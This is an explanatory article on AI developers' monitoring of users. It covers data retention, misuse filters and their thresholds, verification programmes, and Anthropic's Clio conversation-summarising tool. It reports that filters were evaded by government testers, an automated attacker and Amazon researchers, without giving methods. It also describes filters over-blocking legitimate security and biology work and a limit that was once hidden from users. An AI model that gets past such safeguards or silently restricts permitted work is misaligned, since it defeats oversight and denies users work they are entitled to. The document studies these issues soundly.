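# How AI developers use AI to monitor their users, and who holds them to account

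## What developers can see, and why they look

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train AI models and offer access to them. Many of them also monitor how people use those models. Software, much of it AI, checks requests and answers for signs of forbidden or dangerous use, and sometimes an employee reads the text. This monitoring can happen during an exchange or weeks later. Developers do it to enforce their own rules, to prevent their products from being used in crimes and to avoid bad publicity. They largely decide for themselves what to look for, how long to keep the data and whom to tell. How much they can see depends on how the person using a model gets access to it.

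### From developer to end user

People often use a developer's model through a deployer, a business or public body that builds the model into its own product or work. The end user is the person, or the software agent acting for a person, who sends the requests. If a bank uses a model in its customer-service chat, the bank is the deployer and its customers are the end users, who may not know which company's model they are using.

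The developer of a chat app such as ChatGPT is also its deployer, running the model and holding the user's account, so it can connect today's request with last month's conversations. Developers can see more now that chat apps have turned into agents. OpenAI's "dots", personal agents introduced in September 2026, watch a user's connected email and calendar for changes and browse websites on remote computers, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

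Deployers usually connect through a programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the model and get text back. The developer sees the text but often not who wrote it, because the end user's account is with the deployer. OpenAI tells API customers that it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it or if it is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are AI systems that score text for a given kind of content or risk. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs through agreements such as zero data retention, under which the developer keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing them. OpenAI then makes the customer responsible for ensuring that its users follow the rules, though the customer may be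 much less equipped to do so. Even under these agreements, OpenAI keeps an uploaded image for a person to examine if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse in it.

Many businesses buy a model through a cloud company instead, and the developer may then see none of their prompts or the model's answers. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, promises customers that OpenAI has no access to their prompts or the models' answers, and Microsoft does the monitoring itself. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS stores prompts and answers for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days, and stores nothing for an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic requires human review for access to the Fable models, but AWS's staff do the reviewing and Anthropic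 does not receive the text. For most OpenAI models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged as a possible breach of the rules.

Even a careful customer could be unsure who may read what. AWS's data-retention rules allow its staff to review any request to the Fable models, but the abuse-detection rules in its European documentation limit human review to flagged traffic. The arrangements also change quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that in June 2026, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic to use Fable 5 on Bedrock. Anthropic kept this data for 30 days with human review. AWS now lists that setting as a legacy option and no longer shares the data.

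Developers cannot see how people use downloaded copies of their models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can run a copy on their own hardware without sending requests to the developer. If a hosting company runs the copy for others, that company can see the requests, but the developer still cannot. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, contrasted this with cloud access, where the developer keeps the model on its own servers, and developers have relied on the contrast since. With cloud access, the developer can make users log in, restrict what they ask, shut out those who break the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. None of this works on a downloaded copy, whose owner can also retrain it to remove the safety features. Shevlane therefore preferred cloud access, and answered the objection that it concentrates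 power in developers' hands by saying that other bodies could make the decisions about access, or governments could regulate them.

### The rules, and the points at which someone checks them

Developers decide what to look for starting from their usage policies, the rules on what their models may be used for. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and counted 127 distinct prohibitions. Developers make these binding by writing them into their terms of service or a model's licence. Twelve of the 30 had published the weights of their main model, so their rules also covered use they could not observe.

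The policies differed considerably. Anthropic's named 69 prohibited uses, OpenAI's named 46, and that of Writer, a smaller company, named 14. Twenty-six policies explicitly banned disinformation, but only seven named weapons and only seven named surveillance. These counts are more than two years old. They also partly reflect wording, because Klyman recorded a prohibition only where a policy used nearly the same language, and a general ban on illegal use might cover many uses it does not name. Klyman's broader finding, which does not depend on the counts, is that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use and rarely disclose how they enforce their policies. The EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose their policies but not to enforce them. China's 2023 rules require providers to act against illegal use by warning users, limiting functions or suspending the service.

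Developers can detect or stop a breach at several stages. The first is the model's refusal, which they instil in training. A refusal requires no stored data, but the user can rephrase the request or trick the model into complying. The next is a filter that uses a classifier to score the request or the answer during the exchange and can block it. Microsoft runs such filters on every prompt and answer.

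Analysis done afterwards can take longer and use more material. It can include cross-session detection, which means looking for patterns of misuse across many requests, conversations or accounts. Microsoft's system looks for signs of recurring abuse and may then select a sample of a customer's prompts and answers. By default, other AI models review that sample. Anthropic also analyses conversations afterwards with Clio, a tool for summarising millions of conversations with AI.

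Human review, in which a person reads user content, usually follows a flag. Microsoft's reviewers can open only material that the system has flagged or that forms part of a suspicious pattern, and only with a manager's approval. In *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an early outline of its process, Anthropic assigned reviewers to decide borderline cases and audit the automated systems. The last stage is enforcement. Anthropic described automated actions that take effect when a customer's violations cross a threshold, and said it would share sufficiently concerning cases with governments or other AI companies. AWS may email the account holder to ask for an explanation, and may suspend the account if they do not answer. In rare cases a developer makes a referral, reporting a user to the police without being ordered to.

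The later stages exist because it is seldom clear from a single request what it is for. *Distinguishing misuse is difficult and uncomfortable*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of code that checks whether a firewall has been set up correctly. The same code can find holes in somebody else's firewall. More context would help distinguish an administrator from an attacker, but a company gets that context by keeping more user data or looking through more of it. Detection therefore conflicts with privacy, and better engineering can ease the conflict but probably not remove it. OpenAI ran into this problem with its zero-retention customers. It acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks judged each of those customers' interactions alone.

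### An idea from before the chatbots

The case for this kind of monitoring predates ChatGPT. In *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020), Javadi, Cloete and colleagues at the University of Cambridge asked how companies that rent out ready-made AI might notice a customer misusing it. Some of their funding came from Microsoft, one of those companies. "AI as a service" then meant things like translation, object detection and face recognition, which a customer could switch on with a few clicks and without talking to anyone. An object-recognition service that helps run a warehouse can also support video surveillance, and the provider would not know which one the customer was using it for.

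Javadi and colleagues thought providers had their own reasons to find out. A scandalous product labelled "Powered by [provider]" would hurt the provider. Providers also had terms of service to enforce and valuable models to protect from copying. They already recorded transactions for billing, so part of the necessary system was in place.

The proposal had two main components. One would gather the evidence: the time, size and origin of each request, the content sent and returned, by-products of the processing such as the numerical encoding of a face, and profiles of usage derived from all these. The other would test that evidence against "misuse indicators". For face recognition they suggested looking for

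- a high rate of requests, a large number of faces in one image, or many different faces over time, any of which might point to surveillance of a population;
- repeated attempts to find the same person across many images, which might mean that someone is tracking an individual;
- objects on a blacklist, such as placards, which together with many faces could mean that a customer is screening a protest.

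For misuse that nobody had foreseen, they proposed anomaly detection, which compares a customer's behaviour with its own past and with that of other customers. The comparison between customers assumes that most of them behave properly. It also detects unusual behaviour rather than harmful behaviour, so it can flag an eccentric but honest customer and miss a common abuse. In *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, a follow-up from the next year, Javadi, Norval and colleagues tried out clustering, which groups similar data points. It showed promise for estimating how many different people's faces a service had processed, and it could separate common patterns of use from outliers. However, using face counts to learn whether a customer is surveilling people requires the provider to analyse those people's faces too.

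Javadi and colleagues anticipated that difficulty in their 2020 paper. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a provider that monitors content becomes responsible for that processing. Some of the content will concern health, religion or other matters that the law specially protects, and they judged that the explicit consent of the people concerned was probably the only legal basis for processing it. But the provider cannot identify those people, or ask for their consent, without first processing the data. A law that required monitoring, with proper safeguards, might provide another legal basis.

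They also worried that providers might prefer to "play dumb", because EU law shielded passive hosts from liability for illegal material they did not know about. A provider that went looking would learn of such material and then have a duty to act. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) found a similar incentive in the United States. Federal law generally lets companies monitor their own services, through exceptions for consent, ordinary business and protection of their property. It requires them to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but not to search for it, and courts have upheld the reporting duty partly because companies remain free not to search. De Mello Barreto warned that if this model were extended to AI misuse, some companies might choose not to look for it.

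In 2020, Javadi and colleagues could do much of their detection with counts and rates. People now tell chatbots what they are afraid of and whom they are angry with, so someone monitoring these conversations can find far more, but can also expose far more about the users.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Even a very good classifier has a problem at large scale. Mediasat reported in December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. This example uses 1.2 billion as the total, and every other figure in it is an assumption.

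Suppose that one user in a million is planning violence. That proportion is the base rate, the share of all users who are in fact dangerous, and it comes to 1,200 people. Suppose also that a classifier scores each user once, catches 99% of those 1,200 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It then produces

- 1,188 true flags, or about 1,190;
- 12 false negatives, dangerous users whom it misses;
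- about 1.2 million false positives, harmless users whom it flags.

Roughly one flagged person in a thousand is planning anything. In general, if *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of dangerous users that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless users that it wrongly flags, the proportion of flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, this proportion depends mostly on *f*. For half the flags to be correct in this example, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless user in a million.

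Human review does not solve this problem. At five minutes each, reviewing 1.2 million flags would take 100,000 hours, or a week's work for 2,500 full-time staff, who would spend nearly all of it reading harmless people's private conversations. A stricter threshold might catch 80% of the users it should and wrongly flag one harmless user in 100,000. That would reduce false flags to a manageable 12,000 but raise the number of missed users from 12 to 240. Adding a second, equally accurate classifier would cut the 1.2 million flags to about 1,200 if the two made their mistakes independently. They probably would not, since both would flag a crime novelist's draft as violent.

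A real developer faces a harder problem than this example suggests because it does not know the base rate. It can count its flags and, with enough reviewers, estimate how many were wrong, but it learns about the people it missed mainly after an incident.

### What to ask, and why good faith is hard to judge

Five questions help in comparing one monitoring arrangement with another.

1. **Who looks, and at what?** A filter that scores one message and forgets it intrudes less than an employee reading a year of conversations. On Bedrock the answer depends on which model the customer picked.
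2. **Who learns the result?** It may be the developer's enforcement staff, the cloud company, the deployer, a rival developer or the police. The end user may be the last to hear.
3. **What else does the company do with the data?** Text kept for safety could also serve to train models or to study the market. OpenAI states that it does not train on API data unless the customer opts in. Klyman found that some developers use their policies to keep competitors off their models, so a search for rule-breakers can double as a search for rivals.
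4. **What can a wrongly flagged user do?** When AWS wants an explanation, it writes to the account holder. The deployer's own users have no account with AWS and may lose a service without learning why.
5. **Who outside the company can check any of this?**

de Mello Barreto sketched safeguards that would answer most of them: scanning only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, deletion after a fixed period, a ban on police use of the data for other purposes, independent oversight boards, and a right to sue for users whose data someone improperly opens or shares. These were ideas for monitoring that a law would require. A developer that monitors by choice sets its own terms, within the limits of privacy law and its contracts.

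A developer inspects in good faith if it looks for misuse even where finding it would hurt the company, admits what it missed, and uses the data only for the stated purpose. Developers publish misuse self-assessments, which are studies of how people misuse their models that no law requires. But the company doing the inspecting also wrote the rules, earns money from the customers it examines, and holds the only full set of logs. If it reports little misuse, the same low figure could result from little actual misuse, weak classifiers, or a search mostly confined to places where the company expected to find nothing.

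Developers do have some incentives to look for misuse. A developer that fails to notice a dangerous user may face lawsuits and public anger, and one that catches a foreign hacking group can present the catch as proof of vigilance. Developers therefore have good reason to hunt for outsiders whom everyone already dislikes, but much less reason to investigate a large customer or to publish a flag that their own staff saw and dismissed. How a company acts in those last two situations is better evidence of its good faith than a long list of banned accounts, but they are also the cases outsiders are least likely to hear about, unless the company discloses them or they come out in court or through a leak.

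## Filters that check each exchange for weapons and hacking requests

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same model as Claude Mythos 5 for approved organisations and as Claude Fable 5 for everyone. Anthropic runs filters on Fable that check every request while the user waits. They look for hacking, for biology and chemistry that could help someone make a weapon, for distillation (using Fable's answers to train a rival model) and for work on building other frontier AI models. Anthropic gives safety reasons for all four, though the last two also protect its business.

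Fable 5.1 followed in September and Fable 5.2 in November. According to Anthropic's help-centre page *Covered Models*, the real-time filters apply to all traffic on these models, even from customers with zero data retention. This is possible because a filter can score a request without anyone storing it.

### From a cheap check to a weaker model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a technical report on the model, describes a hacking filter with two stages. As a language model works towards an answer, it turns text into large sets of numbers called activations. The first stage is a probe, a small formula that uses these numbers to estimate how likely the text is to concern hacking. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation and Anthropic can run it on all traffic. If the probe flags something, the text goes to the second stage, a separate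 language model that Anthropic has trained as a classifier. The system then uses both results to decide whether to block the exchange.

This setup saves compute because the second stage rarely runs. If the probe uses *a* units of compute per request, the classifier uses *b*, and the probe passes on a share *e* of requests, the average is *a* + *eb*. For example, if the classifier uses 100 units, the probe uses 0.1 and the probe passes on 2% of requests, the average is 2.1 units instead of 100. But the classifier can't catch what the probe misses, so a developer has to let the probe flag generously and rely on the classifier to clear most of those flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google, traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that used little compute rejected most of the negative cases.

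Anthropic's earlier filters had no such first layer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described classifiers trained from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what content to allow or block. On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%, which is a lot to add to every exchange when hardly any are dangerous.

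*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a design that needs much less computing. The researchers tested it on exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with every system set to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A probe combined with a small classifier could resist attacks better than the small classifier alone, with about a hundredth of the computing. The probe's errors also overlapped less with the classifier's than two classifiers' errors did with each other, which suggests that developers gain more from combining different kinds of filter than from combining similar ones.

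When a filter blocks a request, the result depends on how the user reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, an older, weaker Claude Opus model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Through the API, the request fails and the customer's software receives a reason, unless the customer has set up a fallback. Anthropic also keeps Fable traffic for 30 days by default, and can later search it for misuse spread over many requests before deciding whether to act against an account.

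### How much the filters catch

Anthropic tried the hacking filter on ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to write working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%). The flags came after 27 turns on average, so the filter was often reacting to how the work developed rather than to the opening request. Anthropic had weighted the filter's training data towards long tasks like these because it considers them the main route to widespread abuse.

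Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor, reports that the classifiers "fully saturate" a test of harmful hacking requests, meaning they flagged essentially all of them. This is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic defined the categories of harm itself, and once a filter gets a perfect score, the test cannot show whether the next version is better.

These tests also leave out users who try to disguise what they are doing, and filters can be evaded. Before launch, testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got partly past Fable 5's hacking filter, though they could not reliably complete long tasks. Anthropic built an automated attacker that got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Claude Opus 4.8 with its standard filters. Anthropic does not expect to stop every evasion, but it aims to make evasion slow and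 costly enough that it can notice an attempt before anyone uses the method at scale.

None of this shows what share of harmful requests get past the filters in real use. Anthropic can search stored traffic for requests the filters missed, or compare the filters' flags with what its summarising tool, Clio, finds, but either method will catch only some of the misses.

### Where to set the threshold

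Suppose users send a million requests about computer security, 1,000 of them harmful, and the developer is choosing between two blocking thresholds. The figures here are invented.

| Block at a score of | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 or more | 990 | 10 | 50,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 stops another 90 harmful requests but blocks another 48,000 harmless ones, or about 530 for each harmful request stopped. This is worthwhile only if missing a harmful request is at least 530 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Almost anyone would accept that trade to stop requests for help with a biological weapon, but it looks like a poor one if the requests are for hacking advice that people could also find with a search engine.

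Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to be surer of catching the harmful ones. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests the "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The fallback makes a large margin easier to justify, because a user whom the filter blocks by mistake still gets an answer. It also means the filter prevents only the harm Fable could do beyond what Opus could do. For hacking, the difference is large. In a test based on the Firefox browser, the unfiltered model produced a working attack in 88% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 9%.

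Anthropic later published the four categories behind the hacking filter:

- **Prohibited use**, such as ransomware, which the filter should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) or penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to try to break into its systems. The filter should block this too.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but blocks a large fraction of them as part of the safety margin.
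- **Benign use**, such as debugging, installing security updates and analysing malware. Any block here is a mistake.

In Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, a false positive is a blocked use that the filter was not intended to block. Blocking a penetration tester with a signed contract does not count as a false positive, because the filter is supposed to block penetration testing. Anthropic could therefore reduce its false-positive rate to zero and still block a good deal of legitimate work.

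Political pressure has also led to stricter filters. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the filters and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It argued that the researchers had used Fable 5 for routine defensive work, and it found that weaker models could do the same. Even so, it trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

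By September, Anthropic was letting all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, the same general kind of task that had caused the trouble in June. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, which lack human-readable code, because attackers are more likely than defenders to work without the source code.

### What users are told

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That may be far more often than the fraction of a percent in the two research papers, but the comparison is rough because a session can contain many requests and Fable's filters cover much more ground than the earlier ones. The average also doesn't show which users are most affected. For anyone running security work, "that 5% is the job", according to *Claude Fable 5* by the security-testing firm CovertSwarm.

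Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the apps notify the user when the model switches and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Opus 5 now takes over for biology and chemistry requests, and Opus 4.8 for hacking requests. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation and they can edit the message. Anyone who thinks a block was wrong can send feedback, which Anthropic uses to adjust the filters.

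The filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development filters block, even when the model has produced no output. It says that this disrupts coordinated attacks on the filters, and that these categories have the fewest false positives. Users still pay when one of these filters blocks a harmless request. Anthropic does not charge when its hacking filter blocks a request before any output.

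Anthropic was at first less open about its safeguard against building frontier AI models, which limited Fable 5's help without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in the system card, but users could not tell when it was happening in a conversation. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, objected to losing access "in an under the table fashion", as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic fixed the problem quickly, replacing the hidden limit with a visible fallback two days after the launch. The episode still matters for judging good faith, because people cannot contest or work around a restriction they do not know about.

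Even visible fallbacks made the model harder for outsiders to assess. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because of the 30-day retention rule.

### The people whose work is blocked

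Security researchers complained within days, SC Media reported. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, wrote that Fable 5 rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking it to "write secure code" set off the filter. Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use, so the filter made an error by the company's own standards in Suiche's example.

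Biologists had less basis for arguing about errors, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology when it launched Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explained that useful and dangerous work often look alike. Researchers making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

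Anthropic has since narrowed both filters. For biology, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to spell out harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, it promised users of Claude Code, its programming tool, that the hacking filter would intervene about 60% less often per session.

Both figures are weaker evidence about accuracy than they seem. The biology change mostly helped people with questions about health or schoolwork, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 still was not usable for professional biology research or drug development. Hacking interventions fell partly because the rules changed to permit searches for flaws, which does not show that the classifier improved. There is other evidence that it did. In Anthropic's sample of computer-security sessions that an AI grader had judged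 purely defensive, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer sessions than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep loosening the filters. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Customers notice when a filter blocks their work and can switch to a competitor, but hardly anyone notices when a harmful request gets through. The government's intervention in June created pressure to tighten the filters. Outsiders can't easily tell whether these two pressures leave the threshold close to right.

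### Verified access

Better classifiers cannot solve the whole problem because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the legitimacy of penetration testing depends on who is doing it and under what authority. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore set up programmes that relax some filters for people they have vetted.

Anthropic has two programs that give verified users models with adjusted filters. As of September, its Cyber Verification Program gave members access to certain Opus and Sonnet models with looser hacking filters for defensive work, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos models. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, run in partnership with the US government, offers Mythos 5.1 with filters suited to professional research. The other filters stay on, so a verified biologist is still subject to the hacking filters.

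OpenAI has a comparable programme for biology. Applicants need a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organisation, and the authority to apply on behalf of that organisation or the people who will use the model. Their research purpose must fit the organisation's mission, and they must be willing to supply further documents. Inaccurate or incomplete answers can delay or prevent approval.

These checks supply the context that a filter lacks, but they reduce privacy because the developer learns who users are and what they are working on. They also favour people with institutions behind them. A freelance researcher who hunts for software flaws, or a scientist between jobs, could struggle to meet conditions like OpenAI's even with a legitimate purpose. Nationality can matter too. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. An approved user can still misuse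 the model or lose control of an account, so verification reduces the need for monitoring but doesn't remove it.

Access has also come slowly. In June, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers would be able to join within weeks. In late August, it announced that it had enrolled its first participants and that other biologists and chemists would have to use Opus for now.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) raises a wider objection, that businesses using Fable depend on a filter they do not operate. Anthropic sets the filter's scope and sensitivity, and so decides how much risk is acceptable for research and security teams around the world, without any real public governance. The US government has since had some influence through the export controls and the life-sciences programme, but blocked users still have to complain to the company that blocked them.

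## Clio: summarising millions of conversations with AI

Clio is a tool for finding kinds of misuse that Anthropic did not think of when it listed what the filters on Fable should look for. It uses Claude to summarise a large sample of conversations and sort the summaries into groups, so an analyst can look through a few thousand short descriptions instead of a million chats. Anthropic published it in December 2024 and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights.

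According to Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), Anthropic built Clio because it would otherwise know little about what people did with its model. Staff could not read the millions of messages that users send each day, and trying to would intrude on users' privacy and expose the readers to distressing material.

Anthropic runs Clio in two ways. In research runs, analysts see only descriptions of groups of conversations. In safety runs, which help Anthropic enforce its rules, a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Anthropic's published privacy tests concern the research runs.

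### From one conversation to a map

Suppose that Ruth, a nurse in Ludlow, asks Claude to help her write to her landlord about mould in her asthmatic son's bedroom. The steps below follow the 2024 paper.

Clio begins by extracting "facets", or attributes, from each conversation. Ordinary code can extract some facets, such as the number of messages. For others, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads the conversation and answers a set question, such as what the user is asking for. It is instructed to answer in at most two sentences and to leave out names, places and other identifying details. For Ruth, it might write that the user wants to draft a letter asking a landlord to deal with mould in an asthmatic child's bedroom. This leaves out her name and town but still mentions the child's asthma. Other facets might record that the conversation was in English, ran to six messages and scored 1 out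 of 5 for safety concerns.

Next, another model converts the summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, which act as coordinates, so Ruth's summary is a point close to those about other letters to landlords. An algorithm called k-means then divides the points into *k* clusters. It places *k* centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. There can be thousands of clusters, but Anthropic keeps the exact number secret because a spammer could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

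A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then writes a short title and a two-sentence description for each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from the cluster and 50 from just outside it to identify what makes the cluster different. Ruth's cluster might be titled "Write letters to landlords about repairs".

Thousands of clusters are hard to browse, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. Claude proposes broader categories for neighbouring clusters, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to the category that fits best, and renames the categories to match their contents. Ruth's cluster might go into "Help with housing problems", and that category into "Draft letters and personal documents".

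Finally, analysts explore the result as a map or a tree. They can zoom in on a category, or colour the clusters by another facet, such as language or how often Claude refused. An analyst might learn that 140 conversations were about letters to landlords, a tenth of them in Spanish. In a research run, the analyst could not open Ruth's conversation.

### Four layers of privacy

Research runs have four safeguards:

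1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to omit private information.
2. Clio discards any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. The model that describes each cluster has instructions to omit private information as well.
4. Another model reads the finished descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

Tamkin and colleagues counted information as private if it could identify one person or a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff.

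The minimum cluster size is the only one of these safeguards that does not depend on an AI model's judgement. Two established methods, k-anonymity and differential privacy, offer stronger guarantees. Under k-anonymity, every published record must look the same as those of at least *k* − 1 other people. Differential privacy adds random noise so that the published result hardly depends on any one record. Tamkin and colleagues considered both hard to apply because Clio produces rich descriptions in words. Adding noise to a count of 140 letters is easy, but it is much less obvious how to do so for a sentence describing them. They instead combined several imperfect safeguards and tested how much private information got through.

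### The tests

For the main accuracy test, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, spread evenly across 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test was somewhat easier than real use because the researchers gave Clio the 20 correct topics to match its clusters to. In real use, Clio has to create the categories itself.

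Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful topics, the result that matters more for monitoring. Tamkin and colleagues attributed the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which affected both the sorting and the quality of the test conversations, and partly to overlap between topics.

The researchers also checked 200 real conversations by hand, half of which Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Claude had summarised 96% of them accurately. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some requests but usually kept the more harmful ones.

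An AI model graded how well text protected privacy, from 1 (identifies an individual or a small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). Text passed if it scored 3 or higher, where 3 meant that it narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand people. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, about 10% of the raw text failed. After the summary step, about 1.5% failed. None of the cluster descriptions failed, and nearly all of them scored 5.

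This result depends on the grader's accuracy. The grader was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but the researchers had made the examples meant to fail by inserting fictional private details, such as names and addresses, into harmless descriptions. The test shows that the grader can recognise an obvious identifier, but it is weaker evidence that the grader would notice when an age, a symptom and an illness together point to one person.

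Clio is also cheap to run. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, including $45 for extracting facets. At that rate, a million conversations would cost less than $500, so a large developer could hardly cite cost as a reason for not monitoring conversations this way.

### Safety runs

When Anthropic uses Clio for enforcement, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit. This makes sense because investigators may want to find a scam run by as few as three accounts. But it means users' privacy depends largely on who is allowed to see the results. Anthropic limits access to a small number of authorised staff. Safety runs also cover some API traffic, which the published research leaves out, but they skip certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

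Users could easily miss the distinction. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* lists the protections for research runs, including that employees have no access to raw conversations. Only the last paragraph mentions "a different version of Clio" whose results Anthropic can link to accounts.

If a cluster looks suspicious, authorised reviewers can read the conversations in it. According to *Clio* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts this way in late September 2024. The accounts were producing spam for search engines, and many had asked for keywords on the same topic. Anthropic removed them because their coordination broke the rules, even though no single conversation did.

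Anthropic removed two other groups after similar investigations. One used an identical, complex prompt on many accounts to get sexually explicit role-play. The other was reselling access to Claude without permission. Some of the abuse came in formats that a search for matching text would have missed, but Clio grouped it by meaning.

Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected trouble it could not predict in detail. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and used Clio to see what people did with this ability. Before the US general election that year, it had Claude pick out conversations related to American politics or voting, "even if only loosely". Clio clustered these conversations and staff reviewed the clusters. Many were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Others led Anthropic to run Clio again, have staff do a limited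 amount of reading, and remove accounts. Most of the election activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules did not allow.

The election runs show how a search for a few rule-breakers can include many other people. Claude had to pick out the political conversations in the sample before anyone knew which of them, if any, broke a rule. Political opinions are sensitive, and most of these users had presumably done nothing wrong.

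These cases show that Clio can find coordinated abuse that checks on single conversations would miss, but not how reliably it does so. Tamkin and colleagues did not report how many accounts Anthropic removed, or how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent. The spammers and unauthorised resellers in these cases are outsiders whom a developer has every reason to pursue.

Anthropic said in 2024 that it took no automatic action based on Clio's clusters alone. This protection is important because around 3% of the conversations in an average cluster did not clearly belong there. Without it, a user could lose their account because of what other users in the cluster were doing.

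### Finding the classifiers' mistakes

Anthropic also used Clio to check its existing misuse classifiers. Claude gave each conversation in a random sample of 500,000 a concern score from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The two measures mostly matched on which topics were worrying, but differed enough that the exceptions were worth examining.

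Where the classifiers flagged many conversations but the concern score was low, the flags were probably false alarms. The classifiers often flagged people asking for CV advice, perhaps because a CV is full of the personal details that also turn up when someone is tracking a victim. They also flagged programming questions that touched on security or networks, and statistics for fights in the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons.

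The classifiers were probably missing violations where the concern score was high but few conversations were flagged. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. An unflagged conversation was not necessarily a classifier failure, since it may have stayed within the rules or Claude may have refused to continue it.

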